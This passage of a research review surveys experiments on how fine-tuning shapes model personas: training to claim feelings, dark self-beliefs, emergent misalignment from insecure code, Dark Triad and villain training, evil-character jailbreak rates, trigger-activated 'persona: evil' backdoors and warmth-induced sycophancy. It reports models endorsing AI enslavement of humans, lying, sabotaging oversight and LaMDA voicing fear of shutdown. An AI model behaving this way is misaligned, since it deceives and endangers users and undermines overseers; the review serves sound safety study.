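Ishikawa and colleagues trained their models directly on questions about fear of death and the wish to continue existing. The models' talk about death is therefore a trained response, and the experiment is more useful for studying the training's side effects on ordinary abilities.

They trained on 90 of their 100 questions and kept one from each topic for evaluation. Their form of reinforcement learning is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question the model wrote four answers, and the judge scored each from 0 to 10 for signs of will, feeling and an inner point of view, under an instruction to ignore logical consistency. In the standard form of GRPO, an answer with score $r_i$ gets the weight

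$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Training makes answers with a positive weight more likely and answers with a negative weight less likely. If four answers score 2, 4, 5 and 9, the average is 5, so the model moves towards the last answer and away from the first two. Reversing the sign of the reward reverses every weight. The same four answers would then push the model towards the coldest of them, which is why the reversed models make such a close control.

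The table gives the score of the model trained to express feelings minus that of its reversed twin, in percentage points, averaged over five seeds.

| Test | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −1.89 | −0.54 | −0.56 | −1.40 | −0.87 |
| BBQ, text leaves the answer open | −1.62 | −0.82 | −0.38 | −3.58 | −0.87 |
| BBQ, text gives the answer | +1.52 | +0.02 | +0.16 | +0.44 | +0.48 |
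| Sycophancy test, correct answers | +0.78 | +0.21 | +0.45 | +0.28 | +1.57 |
| Sycophancy test, answers changed after a challenge | −0.38 | −0.29 | +0.25 | +1.58 | +2.92 |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. After learning to express feelings, all five models scored 0.54 to 1.89 points lower on it, and the results varied so little between seeds that chance is an unlikely explanation. BBQ tests for social bias. For example, a question might mention an old man and a young man in an office and ask which of them couldn't work the printer. When the text doesn't include the answer, the correct response is that nobody can tell. Accuracy on these questions fell by 0.38 to 3.58 points, while accuracy rose slightly on questions where the text did include the answer.

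The largest of these falls was in Gemma's score on the open BBQ questions, which was 23.85% after reversed training and 20.27% after training to express feelings. The difference is 3.58 percentage points, or 15.0% of the higher score. This was the only one of 70 comparisons in which the relative fall exceeded 10%.

The sycophancy tests measure whether a model defers to the user. In one, the user sometimes hints at a right or wrong answer before the model replies. The models trained to express feelings answered correctly slightly more often, by 0.21 to 1.57 points. Ishikawa and colleagues call this a clear increase in all five models, but for Qwen3-4B the standard deviation between seeds (0.24) is larger than the difference.

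In the other test, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama changed its answer 2.92 points more often and Gemma 1.58 points more often, while the Qwen models' rates barely changed. Whether that is good depends on whether the first answer was wrong, which the overall rate does not show.

If a model trained to express feelings scores lower on TruthfulQA than its reversed twin, the training may have made it less truthful, or the reversed training may have raised the twin's score by rewarding flat, literal answers. Without scores for the untrained models, no one can tell which happened. The gap could also reflect which saved versions were compared. In four of the five models, the version trained to express feelings had drifted further from the original than its twin had, and drift alone can lower scores. Ishikawa and colleagues chose the versions this way to avoid favoring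 their own method. In Qwen3-0.6B, the reversed model had drifted further, yet that pair shows the largest fall on TruthfulQA, so drift is probably not the full explanation.

They found no collapse into invented facts, one of their main concerns. Their closest benchmark to a refusal test is ToxiGen, where scores changed by at most 0.38 points. ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises hate speech, but a model that recognises it can still write it on request.

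### Dark beliefs about the self, with a refusal test

A refusal test would be useful after this kind of training because refusing harmful requests and denying an inner life seem to be connected in some models. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the part of a model's internal state that goes with refusing, the model attributed a mind to itself much more readily. This doesn't show that training away the denial would weaken refusals.

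Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, come closest to testing it. Their training data consisted of brief first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, and contained no claims of consciousness. Each reaction was written from one of six beliefs about the self: worthless, unlovable, incapable, or the opposite of one of these. A system prompt told the model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. Each belief had about 343 replies, and all six used the same situations. The researchers trained a separate LoRA adapter for each belief in each of ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

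The idea comes from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, whose theory underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. On his account, a single belief about oneself shapes what a person notices, how they explain events and whether they try. To test whether this holds for a trained model, Wu and colleagues used a questionnaire with six replies to each situation, one for each belief. They counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. After training, the models chose the reply that matched the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, from a starting point of one time in six, on kinds of question that the training had not covered.

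In three of the models, they also trained neutral adapters on emotionally flat replies to the same situations. This control matters for similar experiments because the neutral adapters alone raised the share of "worthy" replies by 14 to 24 points. The "worthy" adapters raised it by 5 to 17 points more than the neutral ones did.

The beliefs also changed behaviour on unrelated tasks. Models trained to think themselves incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to think themselves capable, on factual questions that both could answer. They were also more likely to give up after being told an answer was wrong. Models trained to think themselves worthless were less likely to state a need of their own. A model fine-tuned on despairing monologues might therefore start turning down questions it could answer. A grader who counted every unhelpful reply could easily mistake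 this for over-refusal, even though the model isn't being cautious about harm.

Wu and colleagues report that the models refused 94% to 100% of harmful requests in all conditions and became no more willing to comply. They also asked the models the questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. The belief-trained models gave misaligned answers at most 0.1% of the time, compared with 8.9% to 17.4% for adapters already known to produce such answers.

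This is the best available evidence that training on dark talk about the self can change a model's persona without affecting its refusals. But it includes no jailbreak results, and a range of six points could hide a small decline. GPT-4o wrote the replies, which were short, so the result may not extend to long monologues by a human author.

Wu and colleagues presented the same dark sentences as the model's own replies, as the thoughts of someone called Sam, and as examples on a therapy worksheet. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22.0 points for the model's own replies, 16.5 for Sam's thoughts and 11.2 for the worksheet, so attributing the sentences to another person reduced their effect by a quarter.

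### Prompting compared with training

GPT-4.1 can be prompted to report experience without further training. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) began an exercise by telling seven models to focus "on any focus itself" and to keep feeding their output back into their input. The instruction did not mention consciousness. The researchers then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. GPT-4.1 reported an experience in all 50 trials, but in none of the trials where it had first written about Roman history, written about consciousness as a concept, or done no exercise. Five of the other models showed the same pattern, with rates between 66% and 100% after the exercise. The exception, Claude 4 Opus, reported experience in every trial even without the exercise.

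The wording may account for some of this. Before the question is asked, the model has already written a long passage about attention from the inside, and a description of "a narrowing, a brightening" continues in the same style. But the result shows that a prompt alone can lead a model to report feelings without fine-tuning, so a training experiment has to show more than a fine-tuned model making such reports.

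Whether prompting or training changes a model more seems to depend on what is being changed. Chua thought that a prompt changed GPT-4.1's preferences slightly more than even training on the model's own replies. For models' beliefs about themselves, the order was closer to the reverse. Wu and colleagues found that the best of five prompts shifted the questionnaire answers by 6.7 to 21.4 points, depending on the model, while training shifted them by 14.4 to 23.9.

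Wu and colleagues also checked how much of each shift came from resemblance between the chosen replies and the text that had taught the belief. After they controlled for this resemblance, the effect of a persona description in the prompt nearly disappeared, while the effect of training remained. The prompted models seem to have picked replies that sounded like the description, whereas the trained models had acquired something more general. But prompts reproduced the changes in behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, so the practical difference between the two methods was smaller than the resemblance check suggests.

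Training has the advantage that its effects persist. Wu and colleagues' models kept 44% to 88% of the shift with no system prompt, or with one that said only "You are a helpful assistant". But this also means that a gloomy character trained for one product could carry over when the weights are reused in another.

A trained self-description can also disappear simply because the prompt lacks the special markers that show a chat model whose turn it is to speak. When Šekrst left these markers out, the models didn't say most of what post-training had taught them to say about themselves, and the omission changed their answers more than any of her rewordings of the question. Hobbyists who run a fine-tuned model at home without the right markers may conclude that the training failed, or that it changed the persona in ways it didn't.

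### Surveys and case reports

Companies in effect run their own versions of these experiments when they decide how their models should talk about themselves. For example, Anthropic's guidance for Claude says that the model may have some functional version of emotions, and Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 express uncertainty about whether they are conscious. Chua and colleagues found that, without any further training, these two models resembled their fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on several preferences. Opus 4.0 also swore about people who try to jailbreak it, but this doesn't measure how often jailbreaks succeed.

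The resemblance fits the cluster hypothesis, but Claude and GPT-4.1 were trained differently in almost every way. Chua noted that Claude talked less about wanting autonomy than the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 did, and that Anthropic may have trained Claude to do so.

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) is the widest survey, analysing 4,595 conversations with 115 models from more than 25 providers. In each conversation, the model named a creative-writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment, wrote a response to it, and then described the quality of its thinking during the exercise. The model denied having preferences at the first step in 11.4% of conversations, and denied having experiences at the last step in 18.0%.

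Denial rates varied widely between models. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family issued denials 82% to 95% of the time at both steps, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. GPT-5.1's denial rate rose from 5% at the first step to 85% at the last. Models that chose a prompt about consciousness were less likely to deny experience afterwards, but DeTure acknowledges that the same training could explain both the choice of prompt and the denial.

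These rates depend heavily on the questions. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters about 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" The Llama models they tested consistently denied being sentient, whereas DeTure found almost no denials in that family. It is easier for a model to go along with an invitation to describe its thinking on a scale from crystalline to fluid than with a direct question about sentience.

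DeTure concludes more broadly that training a model to deny experience teaches it to misreport its own states and is likely to make it less honest about itself in general. The survey cannot establish this, because it involved no training and the providers differ in data, model size and house style as well as in what they teach about consciousness. Kaiser and Enderby trained classifiers on the models' internal activations to detect untruthful answers, and found no clear sign that the denials were untruthful.

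DeTure rightly proposes training models to deny consciousness, or to stop denying it, and then testing their reports about unrelated matters. Ishikawa and colleagues came close to this design with their forward and reversed models. The copies that had learned to deny feelings scored higher on TruthfulQA, the opposite of what one would expect from DeTure's argument. However, TruthfulQA's questions are about the world, not the model.

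Single cases are even weaker evidence. In 2022 a Google engineer published conversations in which LaMDA, the company's dialogue model, told him it had a deep fear of being switched off. Šekrst uses the case to argue that a model's statements about its inner life are evidence of where its words came from, whether it was trained to claim an inner life or deny one.

The same problem affects the striking transcripts that hobbyists publish from models they have trained to speak as sentient beings. The transcripts show that these models can produce such lines, but so could GPT-4.1 after a short exercise in attention. Readers can't tell what the training changed without also seeing the original model's replies and the replies the hobbyist left out. The transcripts are also no evidence about refusals unless some of the prompts were harmful requests.

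## Experiments that train models on villains, dark traits and harmful advice

Wu and colleagues trained models on dark beliefs about the model's own worth, and these models hardly ever gave misaligned answers. Training on bad treatment of other people can have much wider effects, even when the training text contains no dark language.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In February 2025, researchers reported that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to everyday questions after they fine-tuned it on code with security flaws. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment and several newer ones. The original training set had 6,000 coding tasks, each pairing an ordinary request for help with a reply of flawed code and no comment or warning.

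After training, the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks, as expected. But it also claimed that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions. On selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

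To find the cause, Betley and colleagues trained three comparison models. They trained one on secure code, another on the same insecure code but with user messages that asked for it, for instance for teaching, and the third on examples of compliance with harmful requests. None became misaligned in a similar way.

The insecure code was identical whether or not the user had asked for it, so the flaws alone can't have caused the malicious answers. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns the intent that the replies imply. An assistant is behaving badly if it adds a flaw to someone's program without telling them, but not if it writes the same flaw because a teacher wanted it for a security class.

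An anonymous referee, in the article's *Peer Review File*, found this explanation too anthropomorphic and thought that the mention of a class might simply be a strong cue that outweighs the general lesson of the flawed code. Under either explanation, training on dialogue in which the user openly asks for a villain should change the model's default persona less than training on the same lines given in reply to ordinary questions. Inoculation prompting relies on the same idea.

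### Malicious answers alongside refusals

Betley and colleagues also compared the insecure-code model with the one trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model usually still refused explicit requests for harmful help. The other model complied with such requests but did not show the same malicious behavior in other conversations.

The training data may partly explain this. Every request in the insecure-code set was harmless, so the model learned to mistreat users who made acceptable requests but had no examples of complying with harmful ones. In the compliance data, the requests were harmful and the assistant gave users what they wanted, so the model could learn to refuse less while remaining a helpful assistant. This is an inference from the data, and it does not explain why learning to write flawed code would also affect the model's opinions about enslaving humanity.

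The results don't fit the referee's simpler theory that the fine-tuning weakened refusal in general. Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues had found a single direction in models' internal states associated with refusal. The referee argued that a narrow dataset could weaken this direction everywhere, so broad misalignment was unsurprising. But if a general loss of refusal were the cause, the insecure-code model would comply with harmful requests, which it typically doesn't, and the model trained to comply would become broadly malicious, which it didn't.

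Other evidence counts against the idea that the fine-tuning merely undoes safety training. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had received no post-training. The rates are hard to interpret because the model answered every question with code and the researchers had to place their questions inside a web program. One answer was a line of script that displayed "join my cult", which could count as insecure code or as misalignment. In their reply to the referees, Betley and colleagues also cite a follow-up study that found the effect in a GPT-4o without safety training.

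A refusal benchmark can therefore miss this kind of damage, because a model could refuse nearly every request in HarmBench and still give violent advice to someone who asks about an ordinary problem.

In their reply, Betley and colleagues say that the model's malicious behaviour doesn't seem to be directed at a goal. For example, it made no important difference whether a prompt told the model that it would gain or lose points.

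### How often the effect appears

The 20% figure depends on the questions. Besides the eight main questions, the researchers had fixed another 48 in advance, and the referee pointed out that on these all models except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. The researchers replied with much higher rates for GPT-4.1 on the same 48 questions. They also cited a 2025 study by Chua and others, separate from *Consciousness Cluster*, which trained models on subtly harmful advice. The *Peer Review File* gives these rates of misaligned answers:

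| Training data | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 48% | 18% |
| Legal advice | 40% | 5% |
| Security advice | 51% | 14% |
| Insecure code | 48% | – |

The effect thus extends well beyond computer code, but its size varies greatly between models. A follow-up study by Turner and colleagues also found it in chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, which includes the sizes that hobbyists use. It was more frequent in larger models, except in the Gemma family. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not continue in current ones.

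The form of a question also affects how often a model gives misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues got more of them from the insecure-code GPT-4o when they asked it to reply in a data format or inside a Python template, both of which resembled its training data. The Python template also produced misaligned answers in models that had seemed unaffected. A model fine-tuned on long, brooding conversations might likewise behave normally on short factual questions and change only when a conversation starts to resemble its training data. Testers should include both short factual questions and conversations that resemble the training data.

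The misalignment also took time to develop. Betley and colleagues tested the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B every ten training steps. Models trained on secure and insecure code differed in their coding before step 40, but their alignment differed only after about that step. Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping training early would be an adequate fix, because the models were still improving at the coding task.

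Most of the harmful datasets are at least partly machine-written. According to Betley and colleagues, one follow-up study found that incorrect answers written by people also caused broad misalignment, but this misalignment was strongly correlated with incoherence. Training on dark text from novels or forums might therefore produce a different mix of misaligned and incoherent answers than training on dark text written by a chatbot.

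### Training on dark-trait questionnaires

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, used much smaller datasets that contained no advice. The Dark Triad consists of the personality traits narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency towards strategic manipulation). The researchers trained models to give the highest-scoring answers to questionnaires that psychologists use to measure these traits in people. For instance, the models were trained to answer that they strongly agreed with the statement "It is wise to flatter important people".

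The Machiavellian set had 36 items, the narcissistic set 40 and the psychopathic set 64. For GPT models, Lulla and colleagues left out 20 of the psychopathy items because they broke OpenAI's usage rules. A combined set had about 140 items. In each set, half the answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so that a model couldn't succeed by agreeing with everything. The researchers also trained "light" models on the same items with every answer reversed. This gave eight versions of each of seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

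They then gave each version another Dark Triad questionnaire five times, the 27-item SD3, which shares no items with the training sets. Models trained to be Machiavellian scored 4.22 out of 5 for Machiavellianism, compared with 2.73 for the untrained models. But all four dark versions scored highest on Machiavellianism, including those trained to be narcissistic or psychopathic. The training seems to have moved the models towards a general dark character more than towards one particular trait. The light models' overall score fell to 1.89. Lulla and colleagues give the untrained models' overall score as 2.73, the same as their Machiavellianism score, but the three subscale averages imply about 2.5.

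Even with new wording, a questionnaire about the same traits is a weak test of whether anything deeper has changed. The moral dilemmas and the deception task are better tests. In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone would be wrong on any ordinary view, and in another ten the harm would serve a greater good. In the deception task, the model could lie to gain at another player's expense or tell a truth that benefited the other player. The table converts all results to percentages.

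| Response | Untrained | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic | Combined dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses harm that is wrong on any view | 22 | 54 | 40 | 50 | 44 |
| Endorses harm for a greater good | 50 | 71 | 68 | 71 | 72 |
| Lies for its own gain | 34 | 48 | 54 | 51 | 48 |
| Tells a truth that helps the other player | 80 | 74 | 60 | 67 | 77 |

Every figure moved in the direction expected of a darker character, but the models answered only with a number or a choice between two options. A model choosing at random would score about 50% in every row, and the dark models' scores moved towards 50% in three of the four rows. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that their models overfitted to the short training replies and became worse at following instructions, so some of the apparent dishonesty could be noise.

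In dilemmas about a greater good, endorsement rose from 50% to around 70%, which noise can't explain but a general tendency to say "yes" could. The combined dark model endorsed harm about 22 points more often in both kinds of dilemma, as it would if it had become readier to approve any action. The balance of agreement and disagreement in the training data makes this explanation less likely. Comparing the dark models with the light ones is a fairer test than comparing them with the untrained ones, because the dark and light models learned from equally short replies.

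For a similar reason, the reported effect sizes overstate how far the dark training alone moved the models. The calculation covers the light versions as well as the dark and untrained ones, so the values include the difference between dark and light. Eta-squared, the share of the variation in a score that is associated with the version of the model, was 0.65 for the overall Dark Triad score, 0.49 for the dilemmas and 0.21 for total lies in the deception task.

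The system prompt is also a problem because it told the models to emulate the traits implied by earlier questionnaire answers. If Lulla and colleagues kept it in place during testing, they measured a role that the prompt requested, not the default persona. The light models show that training still determined which role the models played, but the tests would not show whether a model would be manipulative towards a user who asked for something ordinary, such as a recipe.

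Lulla and colleagues gave the same tests to 318 people and argue that the models' profiles mirror human ones. The evidence is uneven. Narcissistic models lied the most, and lying was among the predictors of narcissism in the human data. But the statistical model behind that human finding predicted narcissism in new people slightly less accurately than guessing the average would have.

The shift carried over to new questions and to choices about harm, so the models had done more than memorise answers. The study doesn't establish that they talk or act differently in open conversation, and it didn't test refusals or jailbreaks.

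### Raising the share of villain dialogue

Someone who trains a chatbot for a game will probably mix villains with other characters. The referee of the insecure-code article similarly suggested that perhaps only a small share of the examples in realistic training data would be harmful. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the share of villains in *The Rise of Darkness*.

The researchers used RoleBench, a collection of role-play dialogues with 95 characters, and classed 21 of them as villains, including Hannibal Lecter, Freddy Krueger and HAL 9000. They then trained LLaMA-3-8B on datasets of 25,458 dialogues each, in which villains made up 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%. Because the datasets were the same size and their average reply lengths differed by only about 1%, neither the amount of training nor the length of the replies can explain the results.

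As the share of villains rose, the model's scores fell steadily on two parts of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. One part covers threats and insults, and the other covers unfairness and bias. Meanwhile, the model got steadily better at reproducing the characters' background knowledge, their style of speech and villains' behaviour in groups. A steady trend across six datasets is harder to attribute to chance than a single gap between two models.

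These results don't show whether the models would refuse harmful requests, because SafetyBench, like ToxiGen, tests only whether a model recognises bad behaviour. A model that misjudges an insult may still refuse to help with a crime. The villains also range from several serial killers to Jackie Moon, who owns a basketball team in a comedy film, so the experiment can't show whether cruelty, crime or mere rudeness caused the results.

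The results also cast some doubt on whether an openly fictional frame protects a model. RoleBench dialogues come with a description of the character to be played, much as the users in the insecure-code control asked for insecure code, yet the share of villains still mattered. The two findings can both be true, because Betley and colleagues were looking for open malice, and a multiple-choice test might detect a small loss of judgement that never appears in that form.

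Tang and colleagues also tested training that rewards better role-play. LLaMA-3-8B, trained by SFT on the whole RoleBench collection, averaged 0.593 for role-play and 0.550 on the two safety parts. Further training with DPO, using RoleBench's rankings of replies, raised role-play to 0.614 and lowered safety to 0.475. SimPO, a related method, gave 0.617 for role-play and 0.390 for safety.

The trade-off was less consistent in Mistral-Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters. DPO again raised the role-play score slightly and lowered the safety score, but SimPO lowered both, and a third preference method, ORPO, raised both by less than 0.01. A model can therefore become slightly better at playing characters without losing safety knowledge, although this comparison used all 95 characters, not only the villains.

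### An evil character compared with bad advice

Emergent misalignment might come from learning false or dangerous information, or from learning the character of someone who would give it. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They had GPT-5 answer 6,000 user questions on each of health, careers and car maintenance in the character of an evil assistant, a sycophantic one, or a "hallucinating" one that confidently makes things up. For comparison, they used existing answers to similar questions that gave incorrect advice without any particular character.

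They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on these datasets, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the replies. One score measured intent to harm or control people, or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. Another measured how strongly a reply expressed the trained trait, from 0 to 100. If $p_s$ is the probability that the judge model gives to the score $s$, the trait score is the weighted average

$$\frac{\sum_{s=0}^{100} s\,p_s}{\sum_{s=0}^{100} p_s}.$$

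Using the probabilities preserves the judge's uncertainty. A judge that hesitates equally between 20 and 60 gives a score of 40.

In both models, evil training produced far more misalignment than incorrect advice, which left both scores near zero. Incorrect advice lowered the models' results on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, whereas evil training hardly changed them. Su and colleagues conclude that the evil models had acquired a disposition, not just learned wrong facts. The traits also appeared in fields the training had not covered, though evil was weaker there than sycophancy and hallucination.

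The near-zero result for incorrect advice conflicts with the rates of up to about 50% reported for harmful advice elsewhere. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment in the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Scoring may explain part of it. Su and colleagues excluded replies that were merely incorrect, rude or speculative, so a model that kept giving bad advice without visible malice would score low. The advice also differs between studies, and recommending a ruinous investment implies more ill will than getting the cause of a sore ankle wrong.

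The evil set differs from the incorrect-advice set in both its open malice and the harm it recommends, because GPT-5 was instructed to write replies focused on inflicting harm and suffering. The comparison therefore shows that a malicious character spreads easily, but not whether a malicious voice would spread if the advice were sound.

Su and colleagues also tested jailbreaks by framing each of 100 malicious instructions to suit the trained character, without disguising the request. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained usable harmful instructions.

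| Model | Before training | Evil | Sycophantic | Hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–1% | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 81% | 45% | 81% |

These increases are very large. Training a model to invent facts had about the same effect as training it to be evil, so malice was clearly not required. However, the hallucinating models' figures may be too high, because these models had learned to state fabrications confidently, and a judge model could easily rate invented instructions as usable.

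The comparison with the untrained models also lacks a control for the effect of fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning on 6,000 ordinary answers might have weakened jailbreak resistance too, and the table doesn't include the models trained on incorrect advice. Character training probably caused much of the rise, but the table alone can't show how much.

Fine-tuning can also hide such a character behind a trigger. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 malicious replies to questions that began with a trigger, such as "persona: evil", and 500 normal replies to the same questions without it. Without the trigger, the models refused 92% to 97% of malicious requests, so an ordinary refusal test would not have revealed the problem. With the trigger and a suitably framed request, attacks on the evil version succeeded 89% of the time for Llama and 95% for Qwen.

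A trigger of this kind need not appear in the training data. Schneier (2026), in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, quotes the summary of an experiment in which Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, in which the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. It had presumably learned about both films in pre-training. A developer who trains a model to act like a reformed villain might therefore also get a model that sometimes acts like the original villain, even if the dataset contains nothing cruel.

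### Dark tone and bad conduct

A villain's lines usually combine a dark tone with bad conduct, and a developer may want only the tone. Dark vocabulary is not necessary to cause misalignment, however. The insecure-code data contain bad conduct with almost no such vocabulary. According to the *Peer Review File*, the researchers removed all comments from the code and searched it for security-related words. "Payload" remained five times in 6,000 examples, in ordinary function calls, and "kill" and "exploit" did not appear. In a follow-up study by Wang and colleagues, subtly bad advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously bad advice.

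Training a model on bad conduct isn't always enough to make it broadly misaligned either. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

The effect of sinister text without harmful content is harder to isolate. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and misaligned and had it continue sequences of numbers. They left that instruction out of the training data and kept only the requests and replies, which often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on this data, most clearly when the test questions imitated its format. Numbers produced by the ordinary GPT-4o, or by GPT-4o under an instruction to be helpful, caused almost no misalignment.

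*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on a misaligned model's number sequences could cause misalignment even after numbers with negative associations were filtered out. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure-code data, had it produce the sequences, and removed every reply that contained one of 34 such numbers. A misaligned model's output can therefore carry its misalignment in patterns that a reader wouldn't notice, and the dark associations of 666 may have been incidental in the earlier experiment.

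This matters for anyone who generates gloomy dialogue with a misaligned model, because removing the cruel lines might not make the rest safe. A normal model asked to write sad or menacing dialogue would be a better source, although the evil-numbers experiment shows that a prompt alone can also leave traces in what a model writes.

Wu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing gloom without harm, and it is good evidence that training on short expressions of hopelessness doesn't cause emergent misalignment. It is weaker evidence about training on villains, because people who call themselves worthless aren't expressing contempt for others.

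A direct test of whether a dark tone is harmful in itself would train a model on each of four sets of answers to the same ordinary questions: pleasant and sound, grim and sound, pleasant and harmful, and grim and harmful. One model would write all the answers, keeping them similar in length. For a question about a sore ankle, a grim but sound answer might be "Rest it and see a doctor if it swells. Everything wears out in the end." A pleasant but harmful one might cheerfully recommend a ten-mile run. If tone were harmless, the model trained on grim, sound answers would sound bleak on other subjects but give malicious answers no more often than the one trained on pleasant, sound answers. If it gave them more often, training on a dark tone would carry some risk even when the advice is sound.

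## Experiments with emotionally heavy conversations

Training on conversations in which the user is suffering usually teaches a model to comfort people. If the model speaks as if it were suffering, training on those conversations would teach it to express distress. Most of the evidence is about comforting users. Models trained to sound warm kept refusing harmful requests but became less accurate, and some of them lost much more accuracy when the user was sad.

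### Making ordinary replies warmer

The last section proposed using grim but sound answers to isolate the effect of a dark tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran a similar test with a warm tone in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply as if the user's most supportive friend were speaking. They told it to use empathy, reassurance and an inclusive "we", but to keep every fact and add little length. They checked 50 of the rewritten replies by hand.

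They then used SFT to train five models from 2024 on these replies. To measure warmth, they used GPT-2, a small early model, to calculate how much more likely each reply was after phrases such as "My friend said" than after phrases such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the trained models warmer.

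The warm models made more errors than the originals on questions with known answers. The error rate rose by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on TruthfulQA and 8.6 on medical questions. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm version of Mistral Small replied that many people believe he escaped, and cited declassified documents as support.

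The average rise was 7.43 points. The range of 10 to 30 points in Ibrahim and colleagues' summary describes the worse cases. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), has results for each model. The table shows how many points of accuracy each warm model lost compared with its original, averaged over the four tests.

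| Model | Plain question | Sad user | User states a false belief | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 12.96 | 5.24 | 15.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.76 | 11.45 | 4.48 | 10.18 |
| Mistral Small | 15.11 | 9.15 | 13.37 | 13.90 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.69 | 20.84 | 13.16 | 27.54 |
| GPT-4o | 4.09 | 2.27 | 6.80 | 6.90 |

The sad messages were the same questions with an added line such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately". Across all five models, sadness widened the average gap between warm and original models to 11.9 points, more than any other context. Anger and happiness made no significant difference on average, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap.

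But the table shows that sadness widened the accuracy gap between the warm and original models in the two Llama models and Qwen, and narrowed it in Mistral Small and GPT-4o. The original Qwen's accuracy hardly changed when the user was sad (82.7% to 81.6%), so the sad messages didn't make the questions themselves harder, but the warm Qwen's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 60.8%. A developer who tested the warm Llama 8B only on plain questions would have seen almost no loss of accuracy.

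When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. In the worst result in the table, Qwen's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 49.3% when the user was sad and stated a false belief. This is a serious failure for a companion or counselling app, because upset users may also hold mistaken beliefs about their health or situation.

### Was warmth the cause?

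Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, written in a direct and emotionally neutral style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the original models to 13 below. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore doesn't by itself explain the warm models' errors.

Mistakes in GPT-4o's rewriting are also an unlikely cause. According to the 2025 version, GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so facts lost in the first rewrite would probably have been missing from the cold replies too. Yet the cold models stayed accurate.

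The cold-training control covers Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, but not Mistral Small, which lost the most accuracy on plain questions. GPT-4o's cold version also needed a lower learning rate than its warm one, because training on the cold replies was less stable. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. Reply length seems to explain little of the rise in errors. The warm models wrote shorter replies than the originals, but adjusting for this reduced the average rise only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

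Telling a model to be warm in the system prompt had weaker and less consistent effects than training it to be warm. In the 2025 results, the prompt raised Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions by 4.4 points, but lowered Qwen's by about 10 points when the user stated a false belief. For claims of consciousness, Chua and colleagues found that prompting had stronger effects than training.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human writing often links warmth with avoiding disagreement, or that human raters rewarded warmth over accuracy during the models' earlier training. Either would explain why changing the models' style also affected their accuracy. They propose training on replies that disagree warmly, as a skilled therapist might, but haven't tested whether this works.

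### What happened to the warm models' refusals

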